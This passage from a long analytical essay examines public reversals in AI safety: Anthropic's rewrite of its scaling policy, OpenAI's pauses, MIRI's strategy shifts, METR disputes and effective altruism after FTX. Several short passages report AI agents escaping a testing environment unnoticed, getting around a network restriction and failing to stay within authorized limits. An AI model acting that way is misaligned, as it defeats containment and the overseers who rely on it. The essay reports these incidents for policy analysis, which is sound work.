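Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw limited value in its promise to do so. They preferred a company that admits what it won't do to one that keeps a commitment only on paper. They also thought the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that its models had reached higher thresholds. In their view, the Risk Reports would explain Anthropic's decisions more systematically than any other leading company explained its own.

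They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable sign of danger, but a report in which the company calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead wouldn't get the same reaction. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

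In two of their criticisms, they argue that Anthropic hasn't followed its own reasoning through. If no developer can reasonably slow down alone, then Anthropic should be campaigning harder for laws that bind everyone. And if unconditional promises have to be achievable, it could have added some that were, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Anthropic currently sets its own goals and mostly grades its own progress. By April it had reported meeting two of these goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them.

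### The statement at the stock listing

Anthropic kept citing the policy after rewriting it. After Coxon resigned in September, the company said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to the RSP, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. By then, the policy required a delay only in the situations described above.

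The following month Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of ways Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings, including version 3.0 of the RSP. Amodei replied at length, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces much of his answer. He conceded that some were mistakes and, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that competitors advertise their own as more permissive. Anthropic also had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protection against their use in cyberattacks.

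The Mythos delay began around the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the company was evidently willing to hold back a product without that promise. But neither the old policy nor the new one had a formal threshold for cyberattacks. The delay therefore shows that a company can act cautiously even where its policy sets no threshold, which makes the policy look less important than either its defenders or its critics assume. The evidence is mainly Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of the listed cases.

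On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation to attract investors, employees and public trust while weakening its commitments and racing to build AI that improves itself. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) presents the February revision as central to the accusation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, argued that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier promises.

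The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want AI development to slow down, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to speed up. This mix makes the statement less likely to reflect only one faction's opinion. But people who want faster development have little reason to care about a promise to pause, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded a rival company. The signatures are therefore better evidence of many people's distrust of Anthropic than of their agreement about what it should have done.

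The center also accused Anthropic of resisting state laws on AI. According to Exame, the record is more complicated. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not formally endorse the bill. The next year, it publicly supported SB 53.

Some critics did not sign, and the researcher Nathan Lambert found the text too strong. Hendrycks said that some organizations agreed privately but kept quiet because they feared for their relationships or funding. If that is true, audience costs were affecting Anthropic's critics as well.

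Neither Exame nor Mint, which also covered the statement, quotes a reply from Anthropic. When trading opened on 19 November, Amodei made a new promise. He said "unequivocally" that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will remain under human control. The Los Angeles Times does not present this promise as a reply to the statement.

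Taken literally, the new promise goes further than the policy because it has no exception for a close race with a careless rival. Version 3.0 was largely about that exception. The promise also specifies no capability, safeguard or test of confidence, so it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken it. The company made it nine months after replacing a precise promise that had been too rigid.

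### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI revised it to say that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. This resembles the wider escape clause in version 2 of Anthropic's RSP. The public acknowledgement gives OpenAI some reason not to use the clause lightly, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the conditions were met.

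Its most important test so far, the July attack on Hugging Face, did not involve a rival's release. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's models had escaped a secure testing space without their developers noticing. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

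In September another agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Soon afterwards Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

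OpenAI had released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, but this time it shelved a release because of an unwelcome test result. That decision is better evidence of learning than the August pause, which followed a public scandal that would have pushed any company to act. A company that was only protecting its image might have explained away an internal result. But by late September politicians were paying close attention, and another incident could have been disastrous for OpenAI, so caution may also have been convenient.

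OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which shows that a leading company can manage at least a short pause on its own. But Karnofsky was mainly worried about a pause that might last for years, and the evidence in Anthropic's case was much less clear. Everyone agreed that the attack on Hugging Face had happened and was bad, whereas nobody could say whether Anthropic's models had made a biological attack more likely. Both companies' rules used thresholds that someone had to interpret, but OpenAI had much less to interpret because an attack had actually happened.

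### Learning, blocked learning or convenience?

Anthropic probably did learn something about thresholds. In 2023 it expected a model to cross a clear line, which would help persuade others to act. It now says its models have spent a long time near the lines, and no one has been able to tell which side they are on. This finding is specific, embarrassing for the people who designed the policy, and based on tests they ran. Anthropic also kept the public goals that had helped staff build classifiers, which looks like another response to evidence.

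Much of Karnofsky's case for the rewrite rests on the experience with ASL-3, but that experience can't have been what first persuaded him. He started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after he joined the company full-time and three months before it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. He had been advising the company for some months by then, so he may already have seen the problems.

If he was right about those problems, the following year is the clearest example of blocked learning in this history. He says the old policy distorted the company's work on risk every day, yet it stayed in force while he argued for a change, partly because people were attached to the public promise. Critics could fairly answer that this is how a commitment should work, and that a promise the company could have dropped in a month would have been worth very little.

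An observer can learn much less about Anthropic's motives from its removal of the promise to pause. An honest company would have dropped the promise if it had concluded that pausing alone would do no good, but so would a company that mainly wanted to protect its revenue, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Anthropic's choice of remedy is more informative. The pressure on its risk assessments came from combining a heavy penalty with a judgement the company made about itself. Anthropic removed the penalty right away, which was the easier half of the solution, and left most of the judgement in its own hands. This is the strongest sign that it acted out of convenience.

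Events since then offer a better test of whether Anthropic's reasons were sincere. The company justified version 3.0 of its policy partly by saying that rivals wouldn't slow down and that safety had little support in Washington. By the autumn of 2026, rival executives were calling for a slower pace and senators were discussing much stricter laws. If Anthropic's reasons were sincere, it should now be more willing to bind itself than it was in February. Restoring a firm condition for delay in a later version would be a large enough sacrifice to count as evidence of that sincerity.

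## What happened when AI safety organizations changed course in public?

Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, which GovAI calls the most significant so far, is hard to interpret because the company stood to gain from it. Non-profits and individual researchers have also changed course in public, usually with much less money at stake. This removes one of the more obvious motives for changing course, though it doesn't make them more honest.

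### MIRI's first reversal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organizations concerned with AI risk. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into the question and concluded that he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

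This was double-loop learning in Argyris's sense, since MIRI gave up its goal and not just a method. But the only account of it here is MIRI's own, written two decades later, and it flatters an organization that wants to seem open-minded. It leaves out who objected and what MIRI lost.

### A research programme that "largely failed"

MIRI changed its main focus several more times, and in 2017 it began an engineering-heavy programme of alignment research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

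Soares had no new strategy to announce. Organizations that drop a plan usually present the next one at the same time, which makes the failure look like a transition. MIRI said it was still searching, and it spent much of 2021 and 2022 doing so while supporting research on a smaller scale. The admission would have been more useful to outsiders if MIRI had set a target in 2017 and missed it, because they couldn't check Soares's measure of failure, which was how much hope two people had left.

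### From research to persuasion

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now mainly wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until recently it had thought such an agreement so difficult that a technical solution was more promising, despite slow technical progress.

MIRI said it changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and more optimistic about persuading people. The evidence for its optimism came from 2023. Yudkowsky's article in TIME that March was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the heads of three leading laboratories signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI says that at the start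 of the year it would not have predicted this much interest.

A senator's curiosity is weak evidence that governments will sign a treaty. MIRI itself called its policy work very unlikely to succeed, and preferred it only because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

The failure of MIRI's own research is also weak evidence that nobody else can solve alignment in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme like MIRI's has an 80% chance of failing if the problem can be solved in time, and a 99% chance if it can't. The failure should then raise someone's belief that the problem can't be solved in time from 50% to only 55%. MIRI also thought that the rest of the field was making too little progress, but it based that judgement partly on its own theory of what makes the problem hard.

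Some readers of MIRI's announcement objected on these grounds. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. This reader compared the field to physics before Einstein, when progress seemed impossible because everyone had the wrong concepts. Wei Dai, who has argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, recalled thinking then that it was overconfident about solving the problem quickly. He now thought it was probably overconfident about how hard the problem was, which would mean that MIRI had changed its conclusion without correcting the overconfidence that led to its earlier mistake.

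MIRI also published a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she expected persuading laboratories and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. The three years end in January 2027, and nothing enacted so far comes close to the halt MIRI wants. This supports her view, although lawmakers' interest in the autumn of 2026 was the kind of opportunity MIRI had hoped for.

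### What the change cost MIRI

At the end of 2024, MIRI said it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would pay for communications and policy work. It thought fundraising might become easier, because the new case was simpler to explain. If fundraising became harder, MIRI would have to change its plans drastically.

MIRI could change course before knowing whether donors would support it. It had $16 million in reserves and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, so it could operate for just over two years without new donations. A group that relies on one-year grants has to convince its donors first.

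The change also took time. One reader complained that MIRI's end-of-year post gave hardly any details of what it had done in 2024, when it expected to spend $5.6 million. A staff member replied that much of the effort had gone into hiring and preparing longer projects, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper fundraising appeal.

Others worried about morale. One commenter said MIRI had discouraged young people who might have solved the problem. Another had also found the decision demoralizing but didn't hold it against MIRI, saying it had seriously tried for years and should do what it thought would work.

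Wei Dai suggested that MIRI's new position might be harder to leave than its old one. If MIRI told the public mainly that alignment was very hard, and researchers then appeared to make progress, it could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. The commenter orthonormal replied that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong. That is a fair defence of audience costs, but Wei Dai's worry included progress that only looked real, in which case MIRI would lose credibility even though it was right.

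MIRI says it doesn't want to build particular beliefs into its identity, and that it should drop any "stereotypical" MIRI belief or strategy that proves wrong. It has followed this policy more than most groups, but it may find that harder now that it has hired people to argue for a halt and Soares and Yudkowsky have written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The sentence about airstrikes

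Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to enforce a worldwide halt by destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics seized on that sentence. Some months later, a reader on an online forum asked a member of MIRI's communications staff what mistakes MIRI had made in the past six months. The staff member had no list and asked for suggestions, and the reader suggested the airstrike sentence.

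The staff member agreed that it was a mistake. MIRI had not anticipated how people would react, and would probably have made the meaning clearer if it had. The staff member had helped edit the draft before joining MIRI and accepted some of the blame.

This was candid but limited. It concerned only the wording, not the proposal, and few people who had read the article in TIME would see a forum comment. The same reader had also suggested that MIRI should perhaps have its own policy division. The staff member didn't consider the lack of one a mistake, citing legal limits on how much policy work a charity can do, and thought MIRI was unlikely to create one. By the end of 2024, MIRI had a technical governance team. That team does research rather than lobbying, so the answer wasn't exactly wrong, but criticism of one sentence seems to have been easier to accept than criticism of how MIRI had organized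 itself.

### "Aged better than mine"

In the discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the participant who conceded that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine" appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. He and Habryka had debated Anthropic's original policy in 2023, in a dialogue called *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*

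Habryka said in the dialogue that the policy was an IOU on the most important decisions, because it still had no rules for ASL-4. He feared that the promise would quiet the company's critics and that the rules would then never be written. Greenblatt was moderately optimistic and gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce tests and some specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 first.

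The forecast didn't show who was right, even though it had a date and a probability. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, before the two years were up, so the forecast's condition wasn't met and it couldn't be tested. Testing it wouldn't have shown which of the two men was right anyway, because Habryka had said that he roughly agreed with the 60%.

They disagreed more about testing. Greenblatt thought it should be possible to design reasonably good tests of whether a model had become dangerous. Habryka doubted that anyone could write safety benchmarks that would withstand the commercial pressure to pass them. Karnofsky now admits that he and METR overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from such tests. This supports Habryka's general doubt, though Karnofsky mainly blames ambiguous results rather than companies gaming the tests.

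Until Greenblatt publishes the explanation he promised, readers can't tell which of his beliefs changed.

### Did METR and Apollo change course at all?

Three well-informed people couldn't agree on whether METR had reversed its strategy. Habryka complained that METR and Apollo absorbed people and money on the basis of if-then commitments. Someone replied that both organizations had substantially moved away from that strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka said he was confused about what METR had moved to, since most of its effort seemed to go into measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, thought its broad strategy had hardly changed.

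Their confusion is understandable, because METR's tests are useful with or without if-then commitments, as Karnofsky had pointed out. Habryka granted that people had taken this into account when they decided to work at METR. Choosing work that will still be useful if the original plan fails is sensible, but it also lets an organization change its strategy without having to say that the old one failed, and others may then repeat the mistake.

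Barnes did correct a smaller claim, that only two or three of METR's employees were working on technical AI safety before they joined. She had used it to argue that METR had not taken much talent from other projects. Another commenter named 14 people on the staff list with a history in the field. Barnes answered person by person, arguing that many had never held a full-time technical safety job. She then narrowed her original comment to full-time roles and added a note that the earlier version was an overstatement. She still thought METR had not done much harm to the supply of technical researchers.

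| Case | What they conceded | Evidence cited | Time since the evidence | Cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research, 2020 | The programme had largely failed | Its leaders' loss of hope | Unclear; the programme began in 2017 | About two years without a main plan | Some people found it demoralizing |
| MIRI's turn to policy, 2024 | Alignment research would probably come too late | Slow progress; public and political interest | Less than a year for the public interest | Uncertain funding and a year of rebuilding | Praise for humility; charges of overconfidence |
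| Airstrike sentence, 2023 | The wording was a mistake | Readers' reactions | About six months at most | Very little | The questioner found the answer reasonable |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Habryka's view had aged better | None stated, but it followed Anthropic's rewrite | Soon after the rewrite; over two years after the debate | Giving an opponent public credit | The discussion moved on |
| METR and Apollo | No failed strategy | None | Unclear | Unclear | Disagreement about whether they had changed |

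### A test for reversals

Four signs can help an observer judge whether someone changed course because they had learned something or because it was convenient.

It is a good sign if people named beforehand the evidence that would change their minds, but no one in the table is known to have done this for the belief they gave up. Mowshowitz, a critic, gives a better example in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where he promises to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself, and asks readers to remind him. He could still argue about what counts as extended or significant, but he would find it awkward to claim that he had expected the pause all along.

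A reversal is also more convincing if whoever made it expected to lose something by it. By that standard, MIRI's 2020 admission is more convincing than its 2024 turn to policy. In 2020 MIRI told its donors that a programme they had funded had failed, and offered them nothing in its place, whereas in 2024 it thought the new strategy might attract more money than the old one.

Someone who has really been surprised will usually revise other beliefs too, because those beliefs relied on the same assumption. Karnofsky seems to have done this. Besides rejecting the promise to pause, he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had believed, and that he overemphasized protecting models from theft. But all of these revisions are convenient for his employer, so they are weaker evidence of surprise than one unwelcome revision would be. MIRI's loss of hope in its own speciality was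 unwelcome, but MIRI blamed the difficulty of the problem and the shortage of time, and did not publicly consider whether its theory of the problem had caused its research to fail.

Finally, people who have learned something should correct their earlier statements, ideally where those who relied on them will see the correction. Barnes did this on a small scale. Mowshowitz also quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who wrote that the company and many of its staff had made the original policy sound much more ironclad than it turned out to be. Thomas called this poor judgement and said he was among those who had acted poorly.

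Readers can combine the signs using likelihood ratios. If each sign appears in 50% of learned reversals and 20% of convenient ones, each sign present multiplies the odds of a learned reversal by 2.5, and each sign missing multiplies them by 0.625 (50% ÷ 80%). Starting from even odds, a reversal with all four signs would be about 98% likely to be learned, one with two about 71% likely, and one with none about 13% likely.

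These figures overstate the certainty because the signs tend to occur together, so they aren't independent evidence. Anyone who knows the test can also imitate the easier signs, such as an apology for an old claim. Naming the evidence in advance and accepting a real loss are harder to fake, so they should count for more. The test only concerns how someone came to change course. MIRI could have learned honestly and still chosen the wrong strategy, and a company could drop a bad policy for selfish reasons.

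### The reversals that nobody announced

The table includes only changes of mind that the people involved or their colleagues discussed in public. It leaves out organizations that quietly rewrote their plans and staff who never published their doubts.

The public cases probably make admitting failure look less painful than it is, because organizations that expect a mild reaction are more likely to admit it. Suppose 100 organizations privately conclude that their strategy has failed. Forty expect a mild reaction if they say so, and half of those announce it. The other 60 expect a severe reaction, and only 5% of them announce it. An observer would see 23 announcements, 20 of them from organizations that expected a mild reaction, and might conclude that the public is forgiving.

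MIRI could be candid more easily than most organizations because it had large reserves, a founder who had already reversed himself once, and many readers who admire people who admit mistakes. A campaign group with one major donor and the word "ban" in its name shouldn't expect the same reception. Forum comments are a poor measure of how people reacted, because a donor who has lost interest is more likely to stop giving than to write a reply.

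Researchers could find some of the silent changes by comparing organizations' old mission statements and grant applications with their current ones. Unpublished doubts are much harder to find, because someone who keeps working on a plan they no longer believe in leaves the same public record as someone who still believes in it.

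## What did the effective altruism community learn from the collapse of FTX?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the effective altruism community's best-known members and largest donors, and a US court later convicted him of fraud. Unlike MIRI, which could choose when to admit that its research had failed, the community could not put off acknowledging this failure. The failure was clear, but people still disagreed about which of the community's decisions it was evidence against.

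### A donor with a history

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped start effective altruism, met Bankman-Fried in 2013 and persuaded him to take a well-paid job and give the money away. Bankman-Fried co-founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and started FTX in 2019. In less than nine months of 2022, his Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. Some of it went to Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States that housed about a dozen projects. These included the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, GovAI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the community.

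Some effective altruism leaders had heard serious complaints about Sam Bankman-Fried years before FTX collapsed. TIME's 2023 article *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* describes how four Alameda executives tried to remove him in April 2018. In their planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to leave, so the four resigned, along with about half of the 30 staff.

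According to TIME's sources, Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. The sources say leaders played down the complaints as start-up squabbles or one person's word against another's. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that CEA's trustees considered the allegations that year and took no action. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, but MacAskill continued to support him. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

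MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an ongoing investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill later said that he heard about the Alameda dispute only after it happened, and that the complaints were about management and risk-taking. An anonymous forum writer points out in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024) that TIME's sources contradict him on both points. They say people warned him about dishonesty before the confrontation. None of them claims to have warned him of a specific crime or to have foreseen a fraud on this scale.

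### What the lawyers and the regulator looked for

In December 2022, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the work, says his team interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. The team found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

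Effective Ventures published almost nothing beyond that finding. Zach Robinson, who ran the American charity, explained in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) that giving details could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, which lets an organization keep its communications with its lawyers out of court.

The finding matters a great deal for whether anyone at the charity was complicit, but it is very weak evidence of how leaders handled the warnings. A leader who had weighed the complaints carefully could have been just as unaware of the fraud as one who had brushed them aside. Mintz may have learned more about this, since Robinson says one purpose of the investigation was to find out whether anyone should lose an influential position, but outsiders have no way to know.

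The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its own inquiry that month. Its head of investigations said the Commission had wanted to make sure Effective Ventures had protected itself against financial or reputational damage. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, but it also found problems from the years before. Two trustees, MacAskill and Beckstead, also had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, and it was sometimes unclear which organization they were acting for. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and the charity had not followed or regularly reviewed its own financial policies as its income grew. The inquiry found no evidence that these problems had led to an unmanaged conflict over FTX money.

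Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is accurate, but the report doesn't mention the warnings of 2018.

### Calls for a wider inquiry

In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Rebecca Kagan (2024) revealed that she had resigned from the American board the year before because of how it and other leaders had acted before and after the collapse. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown no interest in reform. She wanted an outside investigator to examine the whole community's mistakes and publish the results.

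Rob Bensinger asked for much the same in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024). He wasn't surprised that effective altruists missed a fraud that investors with money at stake also missed, but he wanted to know why word of the Alameda dispute hadn't spread further. Someone in the discussion guessed that an inquiry would take about 100 interviews and a year of one person's work.

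The community's own reform project was much smaller. Julia Wise of CEA and Ozzie Gooen, who runs a research institute, started it in April 2023 and said at the outset that it would not be a retrospective on FTX (Wise and Gooen, 2023, *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations*). Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) report in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* that it took about two person-months. They interviewed around 20 people and advised some organizations on boards and conflicts of interest, but found few reforms that were clearly worth making. They listed a comprehensive FTX investigation among the projects they wanted someone else to do. They also regretted first calling themselves a "taskforce", which made the project sound more official than it was. A commenter on *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* had questioned the project's impartiality because Wise worked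 on the CEA team that handles complaints within the community.

*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) gives the fullest case against a public inquiry. Robinson argues that people with new information would talk only if promised anonymity, which would prevent the investigator from publishing enough detail to satisfy doubters. He also argues that the community's critics wouldn't trust an insider to investigate, and that an outsider would struggle to understand how the community works. The Mintz investigation and related legal work had already cost more than $750,000, and he doubted that another inquiry would find much that journalists and the courts had missed.

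This is a good argument against an inquiry meant to restore trust, but it is less convincing against one meant to improve procedures, because an investigator can learn how a warning got lost without naming the people responsible. Robinson mentions this kind of blameless review, which airlines use, and doubts it would work here either. But the criminal trial was about what happened inside FTX, so the court had little reason to examine how a group of charities dealt with complaints about a donor.

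### Advice to keep quiet

Staying silent on a lawyer's advice is a response to a real legal risk, not a psychological bias. Even someone with no wish to defend an earlier choice might do it, because other people may have to pay for a lawsuit. Effective Ventures faced claims from the FTX bankruptcy estate and eventually returned to it all $26.8 million it had received in 2022. A careless post from one project could have led to a lawsuit that exposed every other project in the organization. So from November 2022, staff and board members needed central approval for anything they said publicly about FTX.

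In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill says that he drafted a post soon after the collapse, but his lawyer strongly opposed publishing it. His advisers thought things would be clearer by January, then kept moving the date back. By March 2023 he was ready to speak, but Mintz objected that his statement might influence other witnesses, and came close to threatening to resign. Mintz's investigation was supposed to help Effective Ventures understand its mistakes, but it also helped keep one of the most important witnesses quiet for most of a year.

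Robinson thinks the communications policy was too strict. When staff pressed the outside lawyers for their reasons, they often found that the advice was broader than necessary, but the few people who could have rewritten the policy were busy with other emergencies. He says the policy seriously damaged the community's ability to make sense of what had happened. Even so, he is unsure that adopting it was a mistake, because it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits.

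Legal advice seems to explain the silence of the first year after the collapse better than that of the second. If it was the main obstacle, people should have become more forthcoming as the legal risks receded. Mintz finished its investigation in September 2023, Effective Ventures announced its settlement in December, and the Charity Commission closed its inquiry the following May. MacAskill did discuss FTX on podcasts in spring 2024, though he still feared lawsuits. But other leaders' silence continued on at least one point. The New Yorker had reported that in July 2022 someone told a private group of leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. Two years later, the anonymous writer could find no leader who had publicly acknowledged this message, except to deny having seen it.

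### Fear for the community's reputation

Someone involved in the early response told Bensinger that there was no inquiry because leaders were exhausted, and many thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring. The person said that protecting reputations had little to do with it. Habryka didn't believe this. He thought that leaders feared the bad publicity from a poor investigation, so they set a standard that no realistic investigation could meet. Both accounts could be true of different people, and neither man offered documents to settle it.

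Some members openly argued for putting reputation first. One commenter on MacAskill's post wrote that the public would take any admission that the movement should have done better as a confession, so it should present itself purely as one of Bankman-Fried's victims. Another replied that outsiders would not believe a denial from people with so much to protect. The second commenter added that a charity in a scandal usually has to satisfy a range of outside donors, but Effective Ventures had only one major donor, Open Philanthropy, which was itself an insider. On this view, nobody independent of the movement had the power to make the charity explain itself.

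Fear also affected what leaders heard before the collapse. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out against him, especially those who hoped to work for its organizations.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Ben West, who worked at Alameda and left before FTX existed, argues in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people like him could not have had first-hand knowledge of the later fraud. Replying to Kagan's post, he added that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud. He said nobody would trust a bank that relied on its executives hearing gossip, or respond to a robbery from within by telling them to listen more carefully. He suggested that companies founded to raise money for charity could adopt some of the financial controls the law requires of listed companies.

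David Mathers objected that "rumour" was a misleading word for colleagues describing serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. Habryka agreed with West that rumours don't work as a defence, but drew the opposite conclusion about an inquiry. He thought leaders still relied mainly on rumours, and that a detailed case study would show them why they needed something better.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing whether leaders had proof of fraud with whether they should have promoted Bankman-Fried. Kagan's complaint was about the promotion, and there can be good reason not to promote someone even without proof of fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of very rich donors are committing a major fraud, and that publicly vouching for a donor is worth +1 if he is honest and −20 if he isn't. In the second row of the table, former colleagues accuse 60% of fraudulent donors and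 10% of honest ones of serious dishonesty. In the third row, they accuse 15% of fraudulent donors and 10% of honest ones.

| What a leader knows | Chance of fraud | Value of vouching |
|---|---|---|
| No information about accusations | 2% | +0.6 |
| Accusations, if they are a strong sign of fraud | 11% | −1.3 |
| Accusations, if they are a weak sign of fraud | 3% | +0.4 |

In the second row, the donor is still probably honest, so a leader could truthfully say that nobody could have known, but vouching for him was still a mistake. West would reply that the third row is more realistic. He cites *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime, for the claim that character is a poor predictor of who commits it. This is a disagreement about evidence, and people can hold either view without being biased. But leaders who had accepted Bankman-Fried's money and praised him in public had an obvious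 reason to prefer the third row.

### Rules that changed

After the collapse, Effective Ventures hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. It also stopped projects from spending money that donors had promised but not yet paid, as some had done with FTX grants in 2022. Board members must now declare possible conflicts of interest when they join and whenever they vote, and Robinson says they often recuse themselves even when the rules don't require it.

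The charity also began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and keeps a list of people whose money it won't take. In at least one case, a project decided not to approach a donor as a result. Robinson admits that the checks probably wouldn't have uncovered the fraud at FTX, partly because the screening tool relies mostly on legal cases and misconduct already reported by others. The charity now also gives more weight to judgements about a donor's character, so the complaints of 2018 might have counted against Bankman-Fried. The conflict-of-interest rules may be just as important, because two of the people who had reportedly heard those complaints were trustees with roles in his philanthropy.

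Every member of both boards has left since the collapse. Robinson presented this in the Washington Post as part of institutional reform. The anonymous writer considers that misleading because Kagan left in protest at the lack of reform. Robinson later did list disagreement with the board among the reasons for departures, along with burnout, conflicts of interest and a misconduct claim unrelated to FTX. Habryka said he had asked repeatedly and knew of no staff member who had lost a job because of FTX.

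The largest change was the decision to break up Effective Ventures and make its projects independent organizations. This comes closer to double-loop learning than the new procedures do, because the boards questioned whether the charity should exist. With the projects separated, a lawsuit against one should no longer endanger the rest. Each project also chooses its own rules, and Robinson expected some to revise the ones they inherited. While the projects were still leaving, Effective Ventures had already stopped regularly reminding staff about its policies, including the one on whistleblowing.

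### Beliefs that changed

Within days of the collapse, MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) that he had thought people were unlikely to misuse effective altruist ideas in harmful ways, and that he "was probably wrong". By 2024 he was still unsure what he and others should have said in public after the collapse, and when, but he was more sure that he should have expected the whole process to take years.

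Robinson became more convinced that effective altruist organizations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. He had leaned that way before he joined, so the conclusion was welcome. A commenter named Ben had believed the same and made a spreadsheet to prove it, listing every major problem he knew of at Effective Ventures and whether outside experts had helped. To his dismay, they had done worse than insiders about as often as they had done better. A second person had tried a similar exercise and also got mixed results. Someone else reasonably objected that experts who arrive after a problem has developed start at a disadvantage. Still, few people in this history did what Ben did, which was to run a test that could have proved him wrong and report the result when it didn't support his view.

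### What stayed the same

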